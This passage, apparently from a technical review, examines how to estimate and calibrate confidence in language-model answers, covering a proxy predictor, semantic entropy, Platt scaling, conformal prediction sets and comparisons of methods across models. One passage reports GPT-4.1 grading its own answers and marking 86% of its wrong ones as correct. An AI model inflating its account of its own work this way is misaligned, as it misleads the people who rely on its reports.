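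The prompt gives the name of the benchmark, the name of the target, the question and up to 800 characters of the response, then asks whether the answer is correct. The score comes from the logits for "yes" and "no":

P(correct) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

This takes about a tenth of a second and needs no further calls to the target. In the main test, Hayes and colleagues scored 1,953 responses to questions that were not in the training data:

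| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and answer length combined | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio ranked the answers far better than any other method that needs only one response. The two methods fitted to marked answers were better calibrated, but they had the advantage of being fitted on half of the test data.

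The per-model results for this test cover only the three weaker models. On new answers from the four strong models, Pinocchio did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.852 to 0.862, but there it was compared only with answer length, which scored about 0.6.

The scores would let a system accept 27% to 35% of answers unchecked, depending on the model, with 90% of those answers right. The saving is smaller if the goal is to get 95% of all final answers right, because a reviewer would have to check 79% of them, starting with the most doubtful. Hayes and colleagues compare this with 100% for checking in random order, but about 48% of the answers were wrong initially, so checking a random 90% would be enough if the reviewer corrects every error found.

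### What does the score respond to?

Part of Pinocchio's AUROC comes from differences between benchmarks. The models were right on only 17% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, but on 88% of those in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Based on the accuracies that Hayes and colleagues list, predicting the benchmark's average accuracy for every answer would yield an AUROC of about 0.75 on the main test, well above the 0.649 of the best competing method. This would require no information about the individual question or answer.

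This shortcut doesn't help within a single benchmark. Pinocchio's AUROC within benchmarks averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.958 on LiveBench, a mixed set of reasoning, mathematics and coding problems, to 0.557 on the HLE questions with images. It was 0.653 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions.

Hayes and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt:

| Prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.863 |
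| Without the target's name | 0.850 |
| Without the names of the target and the benchmark | 0.813 |
| Without the question | 0.805 |

Giving the predictor the names of both the target model and the benchmark raises its score from 0.813 to 0.863, probably because the names indicate how often answers of that kind are right. The target's name alone adds only 0.013. A user's own questions don't come from a benchmark, so 0.813 is a better guide to ordinary use than 0.863.

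The last row is harder to interpret because the names stayed in the prompt and a long response often restates the question. Hayes and colleagues conclude from it that Pinocchio reads the answer and doesn't just estimate how hard the question is. But a bare answer such as "Canberra" can't be right or wrong without its question, so some of the 0.805 must come from other features, such as the topic or the writing style. Hedging words contribute little, since adding or removing them changed the AUROC by less than 0.02.

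A more direct test used 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong. A question's difficulty can't help to rank the answers to it, yet Pinocchio's AUROC within questions averaged 0.726. A predictor that ignored the answers could score above the 0.5 that Hayes and colleagues argue it would get, because the prompt also names the target model, and stronger models are more likely to be right when models disagree.

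They therefore swapped the answers between models while keeping the names in place. The scores still predicted whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.705, so Pinocchio does use the text of the answer. But it might still be recognising a stronger model's style, since each answer keeps its style when moved.

Pinocchio probably doesn't work mainly by solving the problems itself. Versions with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters performed almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.857 to 0.863, although the smallest was tested only on questions without images. The smallest version stores far less knowledge than the largest, and would rarely solve a problem that GPT-5.6 got wrong. When Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to find errors in individual steps of reasoning, which it had not been trained to do, its AUROC was just 0.53.

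Pinocchio's score therefore depends on the answer, but only slightly on which model wrote it. The proxy has learned little about any particular target model's weaknesses.

### New models and new subjects

Because so little of the score depends on the target, Pinocchio can also work on models that weren't in its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested it on 13 such models without naming the target in the prompt. The AUROC averaged 0.814 and ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained.

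This depended heavily on which models supplied the training data. A version trained on only the four strong models had an average AUROC of 0.649 on 11 of the unseen models. Adding GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. GPT-5-mini supplied only 4,584 responses, compared with 19,505 from the strong models, so the amount of extra data alone probably doesn't explain such a large gain. Many of the unseen models were small or old, and their mistakes may look more like GPT-5-mini's than Claude Fable 5's. Some of the models that the proxy learns from have to resemble the target, even though the proxy doesn't.

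Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On four unseen open models, the ECE was 0.21 to 0.30. These models are weaker than most of those in the training data, so Pinocchio's scores were probably too high. After the researchers fitted a correction to 100 marked answers from each model, the ECE fell to between 0.05 and 0.08, depending on the model and the type of correction. A user with a new model therefore needs some marked answers before treating the scores as probabilities, but far fewer than it takes to train a proxy.

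Predicting correctness on new subjects is a harder test for Pinocchio. When Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks at a time out of its training data, its AUROC was 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. This suggests that Pinocchio doesn't rely on having learned the accuracy that goes with each benchmark's name. But the excluded sets were mixed, so similar benchmarks usually remained in the training data.

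When the researchers excluded a whole subject area, the ranking got worse and the ECE was 0.271. About 100 marked answers from the new area reduced the ECE to 0.050 but couldn't fix the ranking. A company with specialised questions may well be in this position, and would need to train the proxy further on its own marked answers.

### Pinocchio and repeated sampling on hard questions

The main test didn't include repeated sampling from the target itself. Hayes and colleagues compared this with Pinocchio on three open models, drawing ten replies to each question:

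| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Granite 4.1 30B | Devstral 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.476 | 0.558 | 0.514 |
| Best sampling method | 0.574 | 0.588 | 0.553 |
| Pinocchio | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.836 |

Drawing 40 replies from Llama instead of ten didn't help, with semantic entropy still at an AUROC of 0.477. Averaging Llama's own token probabilities didn't help either, with an AUROC of 0.413. Semantic entropy was also close to chance for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.489.

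The most detailed results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that was far too weak for these questions. It answered 21% of the 700 correctly. On SimpleQA it got 2 of 100 right, and on BBEH, a set of reasoning puzzles, 3 of 100, which is too few for the AUROC on either to mean much.

Differences between benchmarks matter even more here than in the main test. Llama's accuracy ranged from 2% to 53%, and scoring each question by its benchmark's average accuracy would give an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. Averaging the AUROCs from within each of the seven benchmarks gives 0.75 for Pinocchio, 0.63 for the best sampling method and 0.47 for semantic entropy. Pinocchio is still ahead, but by about half as much as in the pooled results. On the chemistry and GPQA questions, which account for almost half of Llama's right answers, Pinocchio scored 0.58 and 0.60, while the best sampling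 methods scored 0.58 and 0.56.

Sampling worked better on short factual questions. With the same software, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.740 on trivia. Hayes and colleagues suggest that it failed on hard questions for two reasons. Llama often repeated the same wrong line of reasoning, and the entailment model, trained on pairs of short sentences, couldn't reliably compare answers several paragraphs long. Comparing only the final answers would avoid the second problem but not the first.

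## How do scores become probabilities or guarantees?

The ten replies about Australia's capital had a semantic entropy of 0.9 nats, but this score isn't a probability. It depends partly on how many replies the user draws, since the highest possible score rises from 2.30 with ten replies to 3.00 with twenty. Dividing by the maximum doesn't help, because nothing ensures that answers with a rescaled score of 0.4 are wrong 40% of the time. To find out how often a model is right when its entropy is about 0.9, someone has to mark past answers with similar entropies and count the correct ones, which recalibration methods do in different ways.

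### Three ways to fit a probability

Suppose a user marks 200 of a model's answers as right or wrong and sorts them by entropy into four groups of 50:

| Average entropy | Right, out of 50 | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 1.6 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Histogram binning gives every new answer the accuracy of the group it falls in:

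p̂ = right answers in the group / answers in the group

Isotonic regression looks for the step function κ that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − κ(uᵢ))²

where uᵢ is the uncertainty of answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function may never rise as uncertainty rises. If a more uncertain group has the higher accuracy, as at 0.9 here, the method merges it with its neighbour, which gives 68 right out of 100. (In practice it starts from single answers, not groups of 50.)

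Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve:

p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(Az + B))

Here z is the score, and the user picks the A and B that make the observed marks most likely. Assigning each answer its group's average entropy gives A = −1.77 and B = 2.13. For scores between 0 and 1, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), as z, where p is the original score.

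For this model and these questions, an entropy of 0.9 means a 63% to 70% chance that the answer is right, but for another model it could mean 40%.

Platt scaling can correct general overconfidence, but only if accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the score rises. It might not if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. If the score is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, a unanimous answer has infinite log-odds, so the user has to cap the log-odds. The fitted curve still climbs towards 1, even if unanimous answers are right only 80% of the time. This misfit is easy to overlook. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) describes models that Platt scaling can't properly calibrate, although the scaled scores are usually still better than the raw ones. Isotonic regression and binning don't assume a particular curve, so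 they can level off at 80%.

None of the three methods does much to improve discrimination. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, and so does isotonic regression, except for the ties it creates by merging. Binning can change the order. In the example, it ranks an entropy of 0.9 above one of 0.6, but that ranking is based on a difference of two right answers in 50, which could easily be due to chance. None of them can separate a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one, because both start with the same score.

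### How many marked answers?

Platt scaling needs the fewest marked answers, because it estimates only two numbers. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) cites a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana for Platt scaling's success with small samples. About 100 marked answers were enough to lower Pinocchio's calibration error on new models. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the number of answers needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many.

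Binning requires enough marked answers in every group. If accuracy is about 80%, estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 answers, or 640 for ten groups. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) sets a minimum of ten answers per group, which gives a standard error of 0.13. Isotonic regression has no minimum group size. In a small sample, it assigns a probability of 100% to every score better than that of the best-scoring wrong answer, even if only two or three right answers scored that well. A common rule of thumb is to use it only with at least about a thousand marked answers.

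*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* also proposes a hybrid method that fits a Platt curve and then sorts its outputs into B groups. The method needs on the order of B + 1/ε² answers. Grouping the outputs makes the remaining error measurable. With a smooth curve alone, overconfidence and underconfidence within a group can cancel out, so the measured ECE understates the true error.

The answers used to fit the probabilities also have to be marked accurately. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge its own answers to MMLU's exam questions without an answer key, and it marked 86% of the wrong ones as correct. Probabilities fitted to marks like these would be far too high.

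### Scores with no natural scale

ECE compares a probability with an accuracy, so it can't be computed for a raw entropy or eigenvalue sum. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose a test that uses only ranks. Let r(u) be the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. A score is rank-calibrated if, for every u,

P(U ≤ u) = P(r(U) ≥ r(u))

In words, an answer whose uncertainty is among the lowest 10% should also have an expected correctness among the highest 10%. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between the two sides:

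RCE = average of |P(r(U′) ≥ r(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U)|

where U′ is the uncertainty of another randomly chosen answer. In the example above, one of the three other groups has a lower entropy than the 0.6 group, but two have a higher accuracy, so the gap is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for the 0.9 group and 0 for the other two, so the RCE is 1/6, or 0.17. Since that whole figure comes from a swap that could be chance, the measure needs plenty of answers per group. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully analysed its statistical behaviour.

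"Uncertainty in Language Models: Assessment through Rank-Calibration" proves that if answers are either right or wrong and a score's rank-calibration error (RCE) is 0, exactly one strictly decreasing function turns the score into perfectly calibrated probabilities. Rank calibration therefore tests whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression could work, but not whether the result will be useful. For example, if accuracy fell steadily from 66% for the least uncertain answers to 64% for the most uncertain, the RCE would be 0, but the AUROC would be barely above 0.5.

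The measure also works with graded marks, such as word overlap with a reference answer, so it doesn't need an arbitrary cut-off between right and wrong. The choice of cut-off can change which score looks best. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on trivia, the token probabilities of the reply looked worse than the other scores when the cut-off was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8.

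No score was best on every set of questions. For Llama 2's chat model, the degree score had an RCE of 0.035 on real Google queries but 0.179 on questions about Wikipedia passages. Binning can lower the RCE because it can change the order of the groups. For example, it reduced the RCE of GPT-3.5's semantic entropy on trivia from 0.059 to 0.026.

### Sets of answers with a chosen hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a probability for each one. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method builds sets that contain the right answer at least 1 − α of the time. Most early versions for language models needed token probabilities. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows that estimating these by sampling is impractical, because it takes 9,604 replies to estimate one probability to within a percentage point with 95% confidence. But conformal prediction needs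 only the order of the scores, so the paper's method scores each answer by how often it appears in a few dozen replies.

In the simplest version, the score of an answer y to a question x is

s(x, y) = 1 − (replies that give y) / (all replies)

Suppose the user has 99 marked questions, draws ten replies to each, and computes the score of the right answer:

| Replies giving the right answer | Score | Questions | Running total |
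|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 12 | 62 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 8 | 70 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 6 | 76 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 83 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 86 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5 | 91 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.8 or 0.9 | 3 | 94 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 99 |

With n marked questions, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score (100 × 0.9 = 90), which is 0.7. The set for a new question therefore contains every answer that appears in at least three of ten replies. In the Australian example, where the three answers appeared six, three and one times, the set is Canberra and Sydney.

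If the new question comes from the same pool as the marked ones, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 scores, none of which exceed the threshold. This proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, though a poor model produces larger sets. The k-th score exists only if there are enough marked questions, at least 9 for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target.

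Ties make the sets larger than they need to be, because ten replies allow only eleven different scores. Su and colleagues break the ties with two additions:

N = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S

F is the answer's frequency, H is the entropy of all the replies divided by its maximum, and S is the answer's similarity to the most common reply. They choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on separate questions. In one trivia test with a target of 80%, adding H and S cut the average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27. In their main trivia test, with Llama 2 13B and the same target, the sets averaged 2.19 answers, compared with 2.25 for a standard method that used token probabilities. But on questions from web searches with a target of 65%, the best method with token probabilities had smaller sets (4.54 answers against 5.33).

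Other comparisons also suggest that losing token probabilities does little harm here. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that entropy computed from sampled frequencies generally worked better than entropy computed from token probabilities. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* and found that methods without token probabilities tended to have smaller sets and coverage closer to the target, though they had expected these methods to do worse. The reviewed studies used different models and tasks, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

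### When the right answer never comes up

In the table, the model never gave the right answer to 5 of the 99 questions. If there were 10 or more such questions, the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, would be 1, the maximum. The set would then include every possible answer, even those the model never gave. The 90% guarantee would still hold, but only because a set of all possible answers must contain the right one. It would not apply to a list of only the answers the model gave.

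This happened in Mouzouni's tests of three GPT-4.1 models on MMLU, which used ten replies per question and a 90% target. The threshold reached 1, so every question counted as covered under the scoring rule, but the sets of sampled answers contained the right one only 72% to 84% of the time.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the lowest error rate a user can ask for:

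α_min = (marked questions with no right answer among the replies) / (n + 1)

With 5 such questions out of 99, this is 5%. The rule for setting the threshold also counts the new question as a possible miss, so the lowest error rate it can achieve is 6%. With 10 such questions, the lowest rate would be 11%, so a 10% target couldn't be met.

Drawing more replies helps if the model sometimes gives the right answer. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each reply is missing from a set of ten replies 60% of the time, but from a set of forty only 13% of the time. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, drawing more replies doesn't help.

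Dropping the unanswerable questions from the marked set lowers the threshold, but the guarantee then covers only new questions with a right answer among the replies, and the user can't tell which those are. *MiRD* (2026) instead splits the permitted error in two. It first finds an upper limit for the chance that no reply is right, then sets a threshold that limits how often the selection step discards every right answer. If the first limit is 6% and the total permitted error is 10%, the selection step may discard every right answer on about 4% of the questions that have one.

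*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) trains a small classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the right answer will appear among the replies. If the classifier is wrong about a fraction ρ of the questions it selects, coverage among them is between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, for example, coverage is between 70% and 80%. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, coverage averaged 74% in the selected group and 65% overall, so the classifier found easier questions but didn't remove the problem.

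### Abstaining

Another remedy is to let the set include "none of these". Mouzouni ranks the answers by frequency and puts this option last. The score of a marked question is the rank of its first acceptable answer, or the rank of "none of these" if no reply was acceptable. All scores are then finite, and with a 90% target, at least 90% of sets contain an acceptable answer or, if no reply was acceptable, "none of these".

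If the threshold is 2, the set for the Australian example is again Canberra and Sydney. A model that says "Sydney" ten times gets the set "Sydney, none of these", which is a useful warning. But a model that says "Canberra" ten times gets the same warning, because "none of these" is in second place whenever the replies all agree. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Threshold | Sets with a right answer | Sets with a warning | Right answer or correct warning |
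|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school arithmetic | 1 | 95.6% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Film recommendations | 2 | 79.2% | 89.6% | 97.6% |
| MMLU | 2 | 83.8% | 88.6% | 98.0% |

The guarantee holds in every row, but on MMLU the warning is almost useless for judging any one question. These figures imply that sets with a warning contained the right answer about 84% of the time, and sets without one about 82%. Mouzouni calls the warning "blunt" and suggests relying instead on a "reliability level" for the whole task, which is the number of marked questions whose most common answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1 nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, although GPT-4.1 had also marked the TruthfulQA answers.

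Many users instead want a guarantee that few of the answers the system gives are wrong. Ashby and colleagues describe conformal selection, a family of methods that accept some answers, send the rest elsewhere, and limit the expected share of errors among those accepted. If the scores rank the answers poorly, the system may accept very few.

### Vaguer claims

A system can also give a less specific answer. "A city in south-eastern Australia" covers replies that name Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne, and it can be true even if no reply names the right city. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes uncertain answers less specific until they reach the chosen accuracy. On SimpleQA and on real Google queries, answers became more accurate as they became less specific. Vaguer answers can therefore meet an accuracy target that exact answers can't, but they may be of little use to the person who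 asked.

For long answers, the equivalent is to delete doubtful claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only the claims whose uncertainty is no higher than a threshold t:

F_t = {claims c with s(c) ≤ t}

For each marked answer, the user finds V, the uncertainty level at which the first false claim would enter the filtered answer. The filtered answer is entirely correct if the threshold t is below V. With 99 marked answers and a 90% target, the user should set t just below the tenth-smallest V. A usable threshold always exists if an empty answer counts as correct, so the user should also check how much text is left. Li and colleagues object that filtered answers can become too vague or uninformative.

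### What exactly is promised?

The guarantee is an average over questions. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time, and the other 20% are hard and their sets contain it 60% of the time, overall coverage is 90%. A user who asks only hard questions gets 60% coverage. The guarantee also does not apply separately to small and large sets. Su and colleagues tested one method that uses token probabilities and found an overall coverage of 70.0%, but when they grouped the questions by set size, coverage in the worst group was 49.4%.

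Ashby and colleagues note that exact coverage for every individual question is impossible with a finite number of marked questions. A user can get coverage for groups chosen in advance, such as school subjects, by fitting a threshold for each group. But 99 marked questions divided among ten subjects leave about ten each, barely more than the nine needed for a 90% target.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of marked questions, and a user has just one set. Mouzouni calculates that with 50 marked questions and no tied scores, a 90% target gives a true coverage below 85% for about 11% of such sets.

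All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that marked and new questions could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. The assumption fails if the user picked unusually hard questions to mark, if people choose new questions to defeat the system, or if the provider updates the model. If only the mix of questions has changed, the user can weight each marked question x by p_new(x) / p_marked(x), which gives more weight to the kinds of questions that are more common among the new ones. The user usually has to estimate this ratio. Other methods adjust the threshold as new outcomes arrive.

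The procedure works with any model, but its threshold is valid only for the model, prompt, sampling settings and task on which the user fitted it. With a 90% target on TruthfulQA, Mouzouni's threshold was 1 for GPT-4.1 but 2 for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small. For GPT-4.1 nano on arithmetic, the threshold varied with the choice of marked questions and was 1 in 82 of 100 random splits and 2 in the other 18. The number of replies also has to follow the same rule throughout, so a user who draws ten replies to each marked question can't save money later by stopping early on easy questions. If the user applied the example's threshold of 0.7 to a weaker model whose right answers often appear in only one or two of ten replies, the sets would miss more than 10% of the right answers, and the user couldn't tell from the outputs.

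## Does a method that works on one model work on another?

A user can run almost any of these methods, including semantic entropy, on any model that takes a prompt and returns text. But a method may separate right answers from wrong ones well on one model and badly on another, and a score of 0.8 may mean different things for the two models.

A user can nearly always run the same procedure on another model, except where the provider has fixed a setting that the method needs, such as temperature. Rankings of methods carry over only partly, so the method that discriminates best on one model may not do so on another. Users should expect to fit thresholds again, because a rule such as "accept answers that score above 0.8" may let through a different share of errors on each model.

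### Twenty-four methods on four models

Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of their four question sets required free-form answers: trivia questions, questions that combine several facts, and questions within a conversation. The fourth was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They kept 50 questions from each set for tuning and drew 500 others for testing.

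No method came first on every model. These are AUROCs averaged over the three free-answer sets, for the three winners and one pure consistency measure:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| VPD, five replies | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| TopK, five replies | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Degree score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

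SteerConf, which prompts a model for its confidence under instructions ranging from cautious to bold, performed best on both Qwen models. VPD, which prompts for a full probability distribution, performed best on DeepSeek. TopK, which prompts for the model's few best guesses, performed best on GPT-5-mini.

Some of these wins are uncertain. On GPT-5-mini, TopK came out ahead on average only because it scored 0.823 on the conversation questions, while VPD scored 0.727. VPD beat TopK on trivia (0.863 to 0.845) and on the questions that combine facts (0.838 to 0.826). GPT-5-mini got about 94% of the conversation questions right, so each method's score on them is based on roughly 30 wrong answers and has a standard error of about 0.05. The gap between the two methods on these questions may well be due to chance.

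On trivia, SteerConf's AUROC was 0.887 and 0.882 on the two Qwen models but only 0.781 on DeepSeek and 0.773 on GPT-5-mini. VPD's AUROC was slightly higher on DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini (0.839 and 0.863) than on the Qwen models (0.830 and 0.827). A user who had chosen SteerConf over VPD based on the Qwen results would have picked the weaker method for GPT-5-mini.

The differences in calibration are much larger. On the conversation questions, SteerConf's ECE was 4.9% for Qwen3 30B and 44% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini got 96% of these questions right, so an ECE of 44% implies an average confidence of only about 52%. Wang and Zhang think the most cautious instruction had too strong an effect on GPT-5-mini and made it systematically underconfident.

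SteerConf's penalty for varying confidence makes this kind of error worse. Suppose two models give the same answer all five times. One barely follows the instructions and outputs confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 1, for a score of 0.90. The other follows them and outputs 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, for a score of 0.48.

Yet SteerConf ranked the two models' answers about equally well on these questions, with AUROCs of 0.784 for Qwen3 30B and 0.776 for GPT-5-mini. Recalibration could therefore correct most of the miscalibration. Asking GPT-5-mini for a single confidence score gave an ECE of only 1%, but a lower AUROC of 0.682.

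The type of question also affected how well methods carried over between models. On the multiple-choice set, the AUROC of SteerConf, the overall winner on free answers, fell to 0.73 for Qwen3 4B. T3, which is designed for multiple-choice questions, carried over better. It has the model explain every option and then compares the explanations. T3 did best on average on this set, and its AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.87 on all four models.

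### How far do rankings of methods carry over?

A larger comparison also points to the task as the main source of variation. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues ranked 46 methods on every combination of four tasks and three models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Many of the methods need token probabilities or internal states, so the models had to be open. The three used were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, which are all small and old.

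The tasks were answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, staying faithful to a supplied text, and refusing to describe things that don't exist. To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Each value of τ corresponds to a share of pairs in the same order, which is (1 + τ) / 2 if there are no ties:

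| What changes | What stays the same | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Model | 0.09–0.13 | 55–57% |
| Model | Long factual answers | 0.71 | 86% |
| Model | Short factual questions | 0.66 | 83% |
| Model | Faithfulness to a text | 0.34 | 67% |
| Model | Refusing false premises | 0.30 | 65% |

Knowing which methods work on one model helps a good deal in predicting which will work on other models when the task is factual, but much less when it isn't. Results on one task are almost no help in predicting which methods will work on another, even for the same model.

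The figures for a change of model probably overstate how well a ranking of methods carries over. Two of the three models are versions of Llama 2, so their rankings of the methods should agree more than those of unrelated models. Methods that fail everywhere also raise τ without helping anyone choose among the good ones. For example, two methods were among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations. Both measure how unusual an answer's internal representation is.

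The best method could still depend on the model. On the faithfulness task, methods using token probabilities were among the best for Mistral 7B. For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in the answer predicted errors better than any of the 46 methods, with an AUROC of 0.75. Asking Llama 2 13B in text whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67, but the same question was uninformative for the other two models.

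*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) included more recent models in a narrower test. The researchers had 14 models grade student answers to 14 questions in subjects such as essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Seven of the models were commercial, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model graded every answer five times under each of three prompt styles, and the researchers compared 14 ways of turning the five gradings into an uncertainty score. Some used only the grades, for example by calculating the entropy of their distribution. Others compared the models' written reasons for the grades, using graph measures such as degree and eccentricity.

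The rankings of these methods varied most from question to question, less from model to model and least between prompts. The entropy of the grades did best overall, but its average rank for AUROC was 4.7 out of 14 (1 is best). Another method was therefore often better for a particular model and question.

Li and colleagues also measured stability, meaning how little a method's scores and the resulting ranking of answers change as the user adds replies. Stability depended more on the model than on the question or the prompt, so they conclude that users should check it again on every new model. A user who found three replies enough for one model can't assume the same for its replacement.

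Li and colleagues looked most closely at individual models on two public sets of answers. With StableLM 2 1.6B, the least accurate grader, methods that used only the grades worked best. With Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, methods that compared the written reasons did better. They explain this by the quality of the reasons, which were coherent in Gemini's case and noisy in StableLM's. Another possible cause is that a strong model often gives the same grade all five times, so only its reasons vary. Li and colleagues recommend counting grades when accuracy is low and comparing reasons once it passes "a reasonable threshold", but two models are too few to show where that threshold lies.

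### Differences that come from the test

Some of the apparent differences between models come from how researchers mark and combine the answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared common rules for deciding whether an answer is right. Rules based on word overlap often disagreed with language-model judges, and the ranking of uncertainty methods depended on which of the two was used.

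To show how much the marking rule matters, they looked for the rule that most favoured each method. Perplexity, a score based on the average token probability, was among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases when marks were averaged over several judges, and in 44% under its most favourable rule. Even answer length, which isn't meant to measure uncertainty, rose from 31% to 56%. They call choosing a rule to favour a method "correctness-hacking".

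Using one language model as a judge also adds noise. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC reached 0.04, which is as large as most of the gaps in Wang and Zhang's results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as code with unit tests.

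The choice of judge doesn't always affect how methods compare. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with a Qwen model, the new judge marked fewer of the long answers as wrong, but the comparison between methods stayed the same.

Marking errors can also create a false difference between models. If they fall at random, they pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5:

A′ = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

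Here A is the true AUROC, a is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. (When half of the answers are right, this reduces to a formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive.) Suppose a method has a true AUROC of 0.80 on three models, and the judge mismarks 5% of each model's answers:

| Model's accuracy | Share of "wrong" marks that are correct | Measured AUROC |
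|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 68% | 0.70 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.65 |

The method ranks all three models' answers equally well, but it looks much worse on the strongest model. That model makes so few errors that half of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually right. This could explain some of the low AUROCs that Wang and Zhang report for accurate models on the conversation questions. A researcher can check by having people re-mark only the answers that the judge marked wrong.

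As with the reasoning models, an overconfident model can look better calibrated just because it is more accurate. Wang and Zhang found that stronger models generally had lower ECE, but warn that this may largely reflect their accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), models' precision correlated strongly with their calibration but not with how well their confidence ranked answers. An ECE measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the ECE of a model with different accuracy.

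Answer length can mislead in a similar way. On Agnimo and colleagues' faithfulness task, Llama 2 13B made unsupported statements in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest. Any score that rises with length will therefore appear to work well on this model. But among answers of similar length, length itself barely predicted unsupported statements, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57.

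Some differences between the models remained after this control. Two methods that use token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five length groups for Mistral 7B, but were near chance or below it on both Llama models. Length can't explain that gap, so it probably reflects the models themselves.

### When the mix of questions decides the winner

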